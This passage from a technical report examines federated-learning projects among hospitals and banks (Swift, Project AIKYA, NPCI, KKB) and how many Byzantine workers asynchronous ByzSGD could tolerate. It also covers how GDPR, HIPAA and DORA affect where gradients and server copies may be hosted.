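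Saldanha and colleagues used HPE's software and merged the parameters with a weighted average, so one bad member could have ruined the model. A weighted median would not have been safe either, because Duke supplied about 53 per cent of the patients in the three training datasets. With weights in that proportion, the median for every parameter would have been Duke's value. Even with equal weights, three members are too few for asynchronous ByzSGD to tolerate any Byzantine worker. *SwarmMAP*, which classifies cells, also used three members, HPE's software and a weighted average.

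### Fraud detection among banks

Banks have a strong reason to train models together because stolen money often passes through several of them. Their recent trials mostly rely on a central organisation that they already know.

Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran one of the largest federated learning projects among banks. Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024) describe the plan in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*. Each bank would train Swift's model on its own transactions, and a server managed by Swift would combine the results inside a trusted execution environment. The banks would therefore have to trust the hardware, but not Swift, to calculate correctly. The plan also includes secure aggregation, which prevents the use of an ordinary robust aggregation rule.

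Swift (2025) reported on trials with 13 financial institutions, in which a model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions, which may differ between banks in ways that the artificial ones did not.

Project AIKYA began as a trial between BNY and Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. J.P. Morgan describes a later trial that added the Canadian bank RBC and two technology companies, DeepTempo and NVIDIA. The joint model found fraud almost as well as one trained on pooled data. Each bank had its own isolated environment, but all of them ran in NVIDIA's cloud. This is reasonable for a trial, but an intruder who controlled that cloud might have reached every bank's machine at once.

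Two national projects also give a central body an important role. The New Indian Express' *NPCI Launches Pilot AI Model to Detect Fraud* (2025) reports a pilot in which four banks share insights from their fraud systems with the National Payments Corporation of India. In Turkey, five banks coordinated by the credit bureau KKB plan to train a fraud model and test it on real bank data, according to Habertürk's *Kredi başvuru sahteciliğini önlemede yapay zeka iş birliği*.

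| Project | Members | Who combined or coordinated the updates | Most Byzantine workers that asynchronous ByzSGD could tolerate with as many workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast scans, 2025 | 3 sites | the Swarm Learning members | 0 |
| Swift, 2025 | 13 institutions | Swift, under the 2024 plan | 4 |
| J.P. Morgan, BNY and RBC | 3 banks | software in NVIDIA's cloud | 0 |
| KKB, planned | 5 banks | KKB | 1 |

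None of the published accounts of these hospital and bank projects describes a test with a Byzantine server. Their results show that organisations can gain from training together when everybody follows the protocol. Swift's 13 participants would be enough for a serious test of ByzSGD, especially if several banks ran the server copies.

PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026) reports that five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data to find scams. Pooling avoids most of the difficulties of distributed training, but the banks must trust whoever holds the data with all of it.

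### Where gradients and models may go

Privacy laws often prevent data pooling. BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* notes that they can restrict data sharing even between regions of the same organisation. This is the best reason for one bank to train a model across its branches, but those laws may also restrict where the branches send their gradients.

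The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, defines personal data in Article 4 as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify them. Neither passage mentions gradients or models, so whether the rules cover them depends partly on how well an attacker could recover the training data, which researchers still dispute. The Swedish authority's concern about models trained on patient records shows that a hospital cannot assume the rules do not apply.

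If the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation applies, it affects the choice of server hosts. Article 28 requires a binding contract with any outside company that processes personal data for the hospital, and Chapter V restricts transfers to countries outside the European Economic Area. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act also generally requires a contract before an outside company handles identifiable patient information for a hospital.

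Giving the five server copies to independent hosts makes a shared failure less likely, but each outside host may need a contract and is another place where data could leak. Keeping all five inside one organisation avoids most of those contracts but puts the copies back under a shared administrator. Article 32 of the GDPR applies to both risks, since it lists confidentiality, integrity and resilience of systems among the things that security measures should ensure, as appropriate to the risk.

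Banks in the European Union must also comply with the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Article 29 requires them to consider, before signing a technology contract for a critical or important function, whether they would depend on a supplier that is hard to replace or have several contracts with the same or closely connected suppliers. A bank that rented all five server copies for such a function from one cloud company would have to consider that concentration, even if the copies ran in different cities.
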